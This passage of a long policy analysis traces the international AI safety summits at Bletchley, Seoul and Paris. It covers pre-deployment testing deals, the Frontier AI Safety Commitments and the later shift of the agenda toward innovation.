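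The companies and the government also had to agree on secrecy. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the government's tests and not to require testers to identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information. They would ask about a harmless virus, for example, and judge from the answer whether the model could help with a dangerous one.

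On 2 November, the leaders' session adopted a statement on safety testing. The participants acknowledged that new frontier models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, especially for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. They also acknowledged that developers had a responsibility to test their own models. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders tested the models too.

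The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where it was safe. They would work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards. The UK Government published no deadline, minimum level of access or list of models, and the participants did not agree on what would happen if a model failed. The statement left each government to arrange tests of models developed in its own country, under its own laws, which gave the US government the main role because most of the leading developers were American.

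Sunak called the result a landmark agreement, but Perrigo pointed out that Sunak did not explain how it differed from the promise he had announced in June. The visible difference is that the agreement involved ten governments, the EU and ten companies, up from one government and three companies in June. According to the chair's summary, the companies also agreed to support independent testing of the "next iteration" of their models, which is firmer than anything in the testing statement.

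Even so, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that, two weeks earlier, the whole package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He writes for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, and had not been an uncritical supporter of the summit.

### China and the United States

The invitation to China was a political risk for Sunak. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), and others in his party also objected. His team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but they weren't sure Beijing would accept the invitation. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the declaration. ChinaTalk's introduction to its 2024 interview *Matt Clifford* mentions surprising similarities in how China sees AI safety.

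The two-day format made inviting China easier to defend, since China took no part in the leaders' session on testing. Its presence still affected the discussion. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, participants treated cyberattacks mainly as a threat from criminals and other non-state groups, while many specialists in Washington were worried about China itself. Biological weapons were easier to agree on because every country there had already joined the treaty banning them.

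The United States supported the summit but made sure not to follow Britain's lead. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of potentially dangerous models to notify the government of training and share their safety test results. Two days later, as Bletchley opened, his government announced its own AI safety institute. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) took this as a sign that Washington would not give up leadership to a close ally. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, replied that the aim was "sharing", not "hoarding".

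Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit might have pushed the Americans into acting. The timing fits, but the summit may have influenced the date of the American measures more than their content. The US executive order covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as frontier models, and American companies had already promised the White House that they would allow outside testing before release.

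### The dispute over what to fear

In a speech at the American embassy in London, Vice President Kamala Harris raised the main objection to the summit's focus. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Many civil society groups agreed, fearing that governments would neglect discrimination, job losses and disinformation while preparing for a disaster that might never happen.

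Martin divided the people at Bletchley into three camps. One feared human extinction, which Russell had warned about before the summit. The optimists, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, saw the dangers as relatively mild. Martin placed himself in the middle with the "securo-pragmatists", who regard AI's risks as manageable but too varied to treat as a single problem called AI safety.

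He worried about how governments would divide their limited effort. He argued that in the early years of cyber security they had prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" while ordinary software flaws let criminals steal data every day. The comparison is a fair warning about hype, but it depends on catastrophic AI risk being as remote as a cyber Pearl Harbor proved to be, which Russell disputed.

The organisers answered that governments could deal with both kinds of risk. British officials also justified the focus on frontier AI by arguing that existing forums such as the G7 and the OECD mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of rich countries. CSIS counted nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Indonesia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

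The critics had some effect. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the organisers had apparently widened the scope late. The October programme supports her account, since it added a roundtable on wider social harms. Britain, Canada, the United States and other partners also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. But the discussion of present harms produced no new testing plan or institute.

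Extinction did not dominate the official results either. Delegates described current systems as "relatively easily controlled", according to CSIS. Hogarth told the opening session that nobody in the room knew for certain whether the next increase in computing power would lead to new harms, Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported.

### The guest list, the companies and Sunak's legacy

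Most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit met at the British Library because the government had not invited them to Bletchley. Vidushi Marda, an India-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, complained that the invited groups were mostly British and American. She said the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room.

According to UKTN (2023), the government blamed the size of the building for the limited number of places and pointed to the wider discussions that bodies such as the Royal Society had hosted beforehand. Space is a weak excuse, because the government chose Bletchley for its symbolism and decided who would attend. The earlier discussions are a better defence, but their participants could not negotiate the text.

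Kak described the summit as a "complete industry capture" of the conversation. Sunak had said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and his government could point to the new institute as an independent check. The argument over weights gives some support to both sides. British officials asked for something the companies hated, which a captured government would not do, but they gave it up because the tests depended on the companies' goodwill.

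Critics could later add that Sunak had sought official advice about a paid post at Anthropic, as recorded in ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). He applied more than a year after leaving office, and the application is not evidence of his motives in 2023.

It was also unclear whether Sunak was thinking mainly of the public interest. He was well behind in the polls, and Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, suggested that he might have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy. This could explain why he called an international meeting before his government had settled its own position on regulation, though it explains less well the choice of an institute over a licensing system. But Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word, because a summit on AI safety was unlikely to win many votes.

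### How Kingdon's predictions fare

Events before Bletchley fit Kingdon's account of how a problem gets attention. ChatGPT's release was a focusing event, but the UK government acted only after experts and executives had told it what to worry about. The policy window opened in what Kingdon calls the problem stream, through concern about AI rather than a change of prime minister. Because the prime minister wanted both a technology boom and an international role, his advisers could present safety as a way to achieve each.

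The theory also predicts that easy and acceptable proposals will do better than burdensome ones, and they did. Testing through a chat interface placed little burden on the companies and left each government in control. A pause or a licence requirement could have delayed the companies' products, and handing over the model weights would have exposed their most valuable property.

The prediction about preparation fits this case less well. The Alignment Research Center had already evaluated GPT-4, which gave officials a working example of outside testing. But the details of government access had not been settled when Sunak announced the summit, and officials worked out much of the plan over the next five months. The proposed pause had a stated length and a clear starting point, yet it failed. Money, a supportive prime minister and the example of the vaccine taskforce seem to have compensated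 for the missing years of specialist work.

Hogarth's record poses a further difficulty for Kingdon's theory, which suggests there will be a policy entrepreneur behind every successful proposal. Government testing had several, but proposals that failed also had well-connected supporters. Hogarth, who ended up with a senior post and access to ministers, had publicly supported a pause, regulation and a joint laboratory. Bengio, who advised the taskforce, wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they trained or deployed their systems. Both men may have judged that these proposals had no chance and not pressed for them inside the government. In that case, the limits of what the companies and Washington would accept had ruled the proposals out before the negotiations started.

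The host's wishes don't explain the result either, because Sunak asked for a climate-style panel and his officials asked for model weights, and they got neither. Company interests explain the voluntary form of the testing plan better than Kingdon's theory does. But they don't explain why Britain spent £100 million on its own team of testers when it could have accepted the companies' policies and left the testing to them.

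## How the Seoul summit obtained company safety commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below limits of its own choosing. Governments have not promised anything as specific in their own summit texts. The hosts obtained this pledge even though safety was only one of the summit's three priorities.

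### Why the agenda grew

The South Korean government wanted a broader meeting than Bletchley. The day before the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a senior national security official, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks "in a balanced manner" (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak made a similar case in a joint newspaper article.

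Commercial interests may also have played a part. According to the UK government, the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said at the close of the summit that his country would share its successes with low-power AI chips. A summit confined to catastrophic risk would have given him little opportunity to promote those chips.

The British government had no obvious reason to resist, since it described innovation as a particular focus of its own AI policy. But a month before the summit, its plan, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), already listed "further commitments from developers on AI safety". The government put Imran Shafi, the technology department's director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, in charge of the British preparations. De Zoete had also worked on the Bletchley summit and helped set up the British institute, according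 to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Co-hosting therefore kept people who had run the first summit working on safety, with developer commitments as the intended result.

The new topics also did not compete directly with the pledge. Ministers discussed safety in one session and sustainability and resilience in another, and the South Korean foreign ministry held its own AI Global Forum alongside them. The companies' pledge was a separate document, so it did not need space in the leaders' declaration or the consent of 27 ministers. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* did find some merit in the complaint that the extra topics had diluted what made the first summit unique.

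It is unclear whether the British had to fight for it. South Korean officials told reporters that they also expected progress on defining AI's risks, so they might have sought something similar without Britain as co-host.

### What the companies promised

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs, which cover risk management, accountability and transparency. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online collection of AI policy documents.

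The companies first promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They would also consider the results of outside tests, such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

Each company would then set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It would monitor how close its models were to these thresholds, explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples of intolerable risk. Home governments and other "trusted actors" were supposed to contribute, but the company would decide. It could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed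 it.

Next, the companies would explain how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft, and what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They could continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve this, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

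Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. If a new model crosses that threshold, the company has to add safeguards and test again, and hold the model back if the safeguards fail. A second company might set its threshold at the ability to design a new pandemic virus unaided. The second company could release a model as capable as the first company's without those safeguards, and both would have kept their promise.

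The companies also agreed to keep improving their methods and to assign specific roles and sufficient resources to the work. They would report publicly on how they were implementing the pledge, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still share more detail with trusted actors. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that it had involved no outsiders.

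The companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### Sixteen companies, then twenty

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The table groups all 20 by home country.

| Home country | May 2024 | February 2025 |
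|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The companies came from a wider range of countries than in earlier commitments of this kind, though more than half were American and only one was European. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not join.

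Zhipu AI signed the commitments, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement the following day. The official accounts do not explain why. China may have objected to the wording, or to signing a text that followed from a leaders' session to which the hosts had not invited it.

Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that the countries behind the government texts were mostly Western-allied democracies, and describes the signing of the pledge by both Chinese and American companies as particularly significant. Because companies had a separate document, Chinese companies could sign without Beijing's signature. But this left Zhipu AI in an awkward position, since it was supposed to consult its home government about thresholds and that government had not joined the ministers' plan to develop shared ones.

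Seventeen Chinese developers adopted similar voluntary commitments at home, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines", according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

### Policies the companies had already written

The idea behind the pledge came partly from outside the companies. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, together developed and pitched an early form of safety framework, which they called responsible scaling policies.

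Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, describes three aims of companies' voluntary safety policies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because missing their own published standard would be embarrassing. They were also meant to give lawmakers practices that companies had already tried, and to help people agree on the risks. He hoped that politicians who wanted to act would treat the policies as a minimum. If politicians didn't want to act, the policies might be the best option available.

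Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and hoped it would serve as a "prototype" for other companies and possibly inform regulators. Before Bletchley, the British government asked developers to outline similar policies of their own, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in time for Seoul.

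The Seoul pledge drew on all three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that these three companies had released detailed policies before they signed, and quotes them to expand on the pledge's general aims. At the time, a critic of the companies summarised the pledge as "basically" a promise to make responsible scaling policies, in an online forum post titled *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

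The Seoul pledge was stricter in one respect than the frameworks it was modelled on, because it made no exception for competition. METR had suggested that a cautious developer might continue if reckless competitors made the danger worse, as long as it openly declared that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The pledge gave companies only a general right to change their approach and give reasons.

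Karnofsky maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, although the promise not to develop a dangerous model sounds like a promise to pause. He wrote this in 2026 while defending Anthropic's decision to drop its own pause commitment, so he had an interest in downplaying the goal. But an exception METR published in 2023 supports his account.

### A ready proposal or a low bar

The proposal was ready by Kingdon's standard. Anthropic had published its policy, which set out who would do what, before the countries at Bletchley arranged a second summit. By May 2024, three leading developers had shown that writing such a policy was feasible. The British request before Bletchley had also made the idea familiar to other companies, which is part of what Kingdon meant by "softening up."

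Officials would have struggled to write the thresholds themselves. *From Principles to Rules* argues that governments lacked the necessary expertise, most of which was inside the companies. It also argues that even a law requiring companies to have a safety policy should stay fairly abstract for now.

The pledge was also easy to meet for the companies that had supplied its model. In its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government expected new frameworks only from companies that had "not done so already". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had therefore met the main deadline before they signed. The critic on the forum considered the level of the thresholds and the strength of the safeguards "absolutely crucial", but acknowledged that it was hard to write commitments about them. He also objected that the pledge did not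 cover companies' internal use of powerful models, and feared that nobody would notice if a company published a meaningless policy.

However, the other 13 original signatories had no such detailed policy. Companies such as Meta and Samsung had to write one and say publicly what risks they would refuse to take. This was a substantial commitment, and eight of the 20 companies had still not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Company interests therefore explain the leaders' signatures better than the others'. The leaders may have been glad to see competitors take on work they had already done, and the competitors may have thought refusing would look worse than signing, but there is no direct evidence of either motive.

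The pledge was easy to adopt largely because each company could decide for itself how much risk was too much. In Kingdon's theory, low cost and wide acceptability help make a proposal ready, so the theory can't distinguish a good proposal from an undemanding one. Looking back, Karnofsky thought regulators would find it much easier to require what developers already did than what none of them did.

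### What is known about the bargaining

The hosts did not publish drafts, minutes or a list of companies that declined to sign. De Zoete, one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul, is the best-placed witness to have written about the summits since. He is a main author of the memo by Velasco and colleagues, and two of his co-authors are from Google DeepMind, so the memo includes people from both sides of the agreement. However, it discusses how to organise future summits, not who asked for what at Seoul.

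The paper does argue that the summits gave safety teams more influence within their companies. This is plausible, because a safety manager can get help from other departments more easily once the company has made a public promise. Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic, where busy teams agreed to help stop users from bypassing safeguards because of the company's policy. He was writing about Anthropic's own policy, though, and neither account names a company that changed its position because of Seoul.

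The official announcement includes statements from most of the signatories. David Zapolsky of Amazon said the pledge was in many ways the culmination of a "multi-year effort". Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared it to her company's existing framework and welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted Meta's open model, Llama 3, and hoped for continued "streamlining" of international initiatives. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was pleased that attention had turned to disinformation, data security and bias.

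These remarks suggest that the companies wanted to be free to revise their policies and to face fewer overlapping demands, but companies rarely reveal their negotiating positions in press releases. The pledge's wording may be another clue. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in its eight paragraphs, always beside something that could become a burden, such as outside testing or sharing information with a government. A company may have insisted on the phrase, or officials may have included it from the start to avoid an argument.

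The hosts had limited leverage. Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported that by late April three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release had not yet provided access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Outsiders could at least see whether a public framework existed. Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

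### Paris as the deadline

The companies agreed to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which gave them almost nine months. Ministers and journalists would be meeting there anyway and could ask any company that had signed whether it had published its framework, so enforcing the deadline required no new institution.

Velasco and colleagues consider the summits' regular schedule essential for turning early discussions into firm commitments. De Zoete was assessing his own work here, but the later signatures fit his view. The British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai to the list of signatories three days before the Paris summit opened. Labour had replaced Sunak's government by then, so the pledge had survived a change of government in one of the two host countries. The approaching summit may have prompted the four companies to sign, or officials may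 have delayed the announcement until it would get more attention.

The deadline applied only to the first publication of the frameworks. The companies set no date for reviewing the frameworks or showing that they had followed them, and did not name a later summit at which to report again. The British and South Korean hosts could not control how much time the French government would give to safety. In May 2024, French officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit.

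## Why safety proposals lost ground at the Paris summit

The French government had been planning a broader meeting since the spring before the AI Action Summit. Labour then replaced Sunak's government in Britain, and Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the summit. The summit statement was already finished when the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to Paris to talk about AI safety, which became the most quoted line of the summit. The order of these events is some of the best evidence about why the safety proposals lost their place.

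### The French plan

The French agenda grew out of *AI* (2024), a report that the government-appointed French Artificial Intelligence Commission delivered that March. The commission worried most about France falling behind. It put American investment in AI at 20 times the French level and called for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. It rejected "horror scenarios" in which today's systems end humanity, although it expected machines to overtake people gradually in many fields. It took other risks more seriously, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of AI in a few countries or companies.

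The commission supported international rules. It wanted France to use the summit to found a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and review AI research as the UN's climate panel reviews climate research. This proposal went further than any text from Bletchley or Seoul. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the organization's seats, and researchers, companies and other groups would share the rest.

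Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, was finishing its report when an aide to President Macron asked her to become the president's special envoy on AI and prepare the summit. She had a doctorate in AI and had run the mobile phone industry's international association. Like Matt Clifford before Bletchley, she helped develop proposals and then organised the meeting that would consider them. In the summit's press kit, Bouverot mentioned the commission's work as background to the event.

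The summit had five tracks, which correspond closely to the commission's ideas. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues, described the tracks about three weeks before the summit opened.

| Summit track | The commission's proposal | Outcome in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A World AI Organization | No new organisation |
| Public interest AI | An international fund of about €500 million a year | Current AI, a foundation with a $400 million endowment |
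| Future of work | An international project on AI and employment | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Shared data and a more open market | Investment pledges, including €109 billion for France |
| Trust in AI | Common standards and tests for safe AI | General language on safety, no common tests |

The commission's most demanding proposal failed, as the most demanding ones had at Bletchley, even though the commission's co-chair was running the summit. The reasons are unclear, but by February 2025 Macron was promising to simplify European regulation, which would have been hard to reconcile with creating a body to set binding standards.

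Safety had only a small place in the plan. In July 2024, Pouget wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already deprioritised the risks of frontier AI. He attributed this partly to a suspicion that warnings about those risks helped justify rules protecting the dominant American companies from competitors. For example, the United States planned to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The French commission called this an attempt to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier.

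France also had its own AI company to protect, the Paris start-up Mistral AI, which investors had recently valued at $2 billion. The French government had nearly caused the EU's AI law to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. Pouget thought France would have to convince other countries that it wasn't only trying to help its own companies.

Bouverot was open about the change. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes her view that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks". Shortly before the summit, she told a journalist that there was no evidence yet that AI could escape human control, and that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment". She also thought AI companies had already made plenty of commitments, so she wanted to streamline these rather than add more. But in an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025)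 listed loss of control among the concerns AI raises. She may have accepted that people worried about it without thinking governments should prioritize it.

France deliberately invited a wider group of about 90 countries and worked hard to include China. Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024, and Bouverot's team visited Beijing that November. China, which had not joined the ministers' agreement in Seoul, signed the Paris statement.

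### What became of the shared risk thresholds

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but did not choose a government or organisation to lead the work or decide who would receive the results. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", but her party lost power six weeks later.

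The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took up the subject in July. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* cited the Seoul pledge, but OECD staff launched it on behalf of the leaders of an expert group, not the 27 ministers. The staff asked basic questions, such as whether computing power was a suitable measure and what should happen to a system that exceeded a threshold.

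A survey of experts followed in September and October. As Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, explain, 166 of the 379 people they invited took part and 116 finished. The experts rated 98 statements about several kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model.
- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and how good its safeguards are.
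- A risk threshold combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.
- A red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

Most experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to check them, that authorities should be able to enforce them, and that companies should disclose when a model crosses one. They disagreed about the role of compute thresholds, the number of levels, how to justify a particular limit, and what a company should do after crossing a threshold, beyond reporting it. A government would need an answer to the last question before it could use any threshold.

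Even the agreement may be weaker than it looks. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. When the team presented early results in November 2024, members of the expert group raised doubts about whether thresholds were suitable, according to the OECD's meeting summary (2025). A speed limit makes sense because driving becomes much more dangerous above a certain speed, but a threshold may be less suitable where risk does not rise in that way. Some members also pointed out that how much risk to tolerate is a question of values, which better measurement cannot settle.

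On the morning of 7 February 2025, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, describes it as an official side event of the summit. The speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, as well as experts on nuclear safety and aviation. The chair of the summit's working group on safety gave one of the introductions.

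The participants discussed how other industries set limits. American aviation regulators, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought frontier AI was too new and changed too quickly for such precise figures. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers ended with questions for further research, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold. They wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process". The ministers in Seoul had asked for proposals almost nine months earlier.

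EU governments had finished voting to endorse the Paris statement the evening before the session, so even a complete proposal from Palaiseau would have come too late to change the text. Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025, six months after the summit.

The pledge had few defenders by then. Dennis and colleagues listed three initiatives that needed progress updates in Paris: the companies' safety commitments, the scientific report and the network of institutes. They left out the ministers' thresholds, although Robert Trager, one of the co-authors, was also working on the survey and would moderate the panels at Palaiseau. They thought that locking in earlier commitments might be more important than strengthening them while a new US administration settled in. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did make recommendations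 on the subject for the summit. It quoted the Seoul pledge and complained that work on many urgent problems lacked coordination.

### The leaders who had gone

The governments that had promoted safety in Seoul were also weaker by February 2025. Sunak had lost the British election in July. President Yoon of South Korea, his co-host, had declared martial law in December, and parliament had impeached him within days. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office. France's prime minister had lost a confidence vote in December, but Macron remained president and the plans for the summit continued.

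After Labour replaced Sunak's government, it continued much of his work on AI safety. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and in November the British institute had co-hosted a conference where companies compared their safety frameworks. But Britain was a guest in Paris and could not set the agenda.

### Two days at the Grand Palais

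Much of the talk on the first morning was about a leaked copy of the statement. In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, called it vague and lacking in firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged governments not to sign.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recall in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The programme had no place for the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks to report on them. Organisations instead held hastily arranged sessions in hotels around Paris, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh also noticed that speakers said little about AI's present harms.

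These three writers all wanted a summit on safety, so their descriptions warrant some caution. But CSIS similarly reported that none of the companies presented its framework at the main event, and that they used the stage to promote new products. CSIS was more positive about the side events, around 100 of which took place over ten days, some of them on the loss of human control.

Vance spoke on the second day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, adding that safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) gives this wording, which some other accounts shorten. Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial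 from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

The French hosts had already changed the international debate on AI before Vice President JD Vance spoke, although the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for changing it. Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on AI's opportunities, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported that Macron told the audience Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised €50 billion of public money. Vance and his hosts disagreed mainly about European regulation and international cooperation,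 and he left before von der Leyen's speech.

### The American and British refusals

A British government spokesperson told the Financial Times that Britain refused to sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Campos and Touzet thought this could mean that Britain was willing to defend the Bletchley approach. The government's explanation is credible because the text left out the biological and cyber risks that British ministers had put into earlier statements. Pouget had also warned the French in July that backing away from previous agreements could antagonise their allies. But by refusing, Britain also avoided endorsing a text that its closest ally had rejected, and the public record does not show which consideration mattered more.

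The American reasons are known mainly from press reports and speculation. CSIS reported that the US government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day that Washington had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

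If this report is right, it provides a useful test of American influence. The French left existential risk, which they had already dismissed, out of the final statement. They kept the environment and the United Nations, which they cared about, although this may be why the Americans did not sign. An American demand may have been decisive, but it was probably not the only reason for the omission. The Bletchley Declaration had not used the word "existential" either. The test would be stronger if it were clear when the Americans made their demands and what the draft contained at the time.

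Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit declaration for different reasons. The British government said it wanted more on security, while the reported American objections were mostly to other parts of the text, so it would be a mistake to count both countries as opponents of AI safety.

### A process abandoned or a narrow agenda corrected

Many people who had supported the earlier summits thought the French had abandoned a process that was working. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Stuart Russell told a journalist beforehand that people concerned about safety believed the subject had been "downgraded". The United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already discussing jobs, access to AI and its effects on society. The critics' best argument, made by Dennis and colleagues, was that only the summits concentrated on advanced AI and brought American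 and Chinese officials together with the companies that built it. A broader summit would add to the other forums' work but leave no forum doing what the earlier summits had done.

Other people thought the first summits had been too narrow. The commentary republished by eTrade for all called Paris a success that had rebalanced the debate about AI's risks. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that talk of existential harm often gives policymakers nothing specific to do. According to Pouget, many governments worry most about missing AI's benefits. Most of the countries represented in Paris had not had a chance to take part in the earlier summits.

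This is a good argument for adding subjects to the agenda, but a weaker one for removing safety from it. The Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and still obtained the firmest company pledge of the series. The French could have invited the same countries, set up the same foundation and also given the companies an hour to present their safety frameworks.

The summit's results on the new subjects were also modest. CSIS found few concrete actions in the statement and said the environmental part lacked substantial commitments. Outside the statement, Current AI had significant funding, and France launched a coalition on AI's environmental impact with 11 countries and 37 technology companies. CSIS also thought the wider membership made agreement much more difficult.

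Some parts of the process had achieved little before Paris, which critics overlook when they describe the summit as the end of a successful process. The threshold pledge had gone almost nine months without a draft, and most of that delay was unrelated to the summit's programme.

### Testing the explanations

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests several possible reasons for governments' loss of interest in AI safety, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. She does not try to choose between them, though the dates make it partly possible to do so.

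Trump's election in November 2024 came too late to explain the agenda. The French commission had published its ideas for the summit in March, French officials were describing safety as one of five topics in May, and Pouget saw the shift in July. Trump's government may still have affected the wording, but it had only 17 days between his inauguration and the EU's vote on the text. The change of government also removed a likely source of resistance, since Biden's officials had supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts and might have asked for more. A French draft from before the inauguration would help to settle how much American pressure mattered. If it contained Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm, that pressure would look much more important.

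Economic competition could have weakened safety proposals early in the summit's planning or shortly before it opened. In late January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a French government strategy from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, the prime minister called DeepSeek a Chinese "meteorite" that had restarted the AI race. The release may have affected the summit speeches, but the five tracks were already months old.

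The older fear of falling behind the United States is a better explanation, because the commission had built its whole plan around it. That fear is a large part of why the host made its choice, so it is consistent with the idea that the choice was decisive. The two explanations would be separate if a host with little industry of its own to promote still moved safety to the margins.

Safety advocates also made mistakes. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. They had expected the French to respect the process that Bletchley began, even with a different emphasis. This is surprising, given how early the French had announced their plans. Whittlestone advises connecting safety to other aims that governments already have and preparing detailed policies for the next time interest rises. Her advice is for the future, so her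 article is not evidence that better preparation would have worked in Paris.

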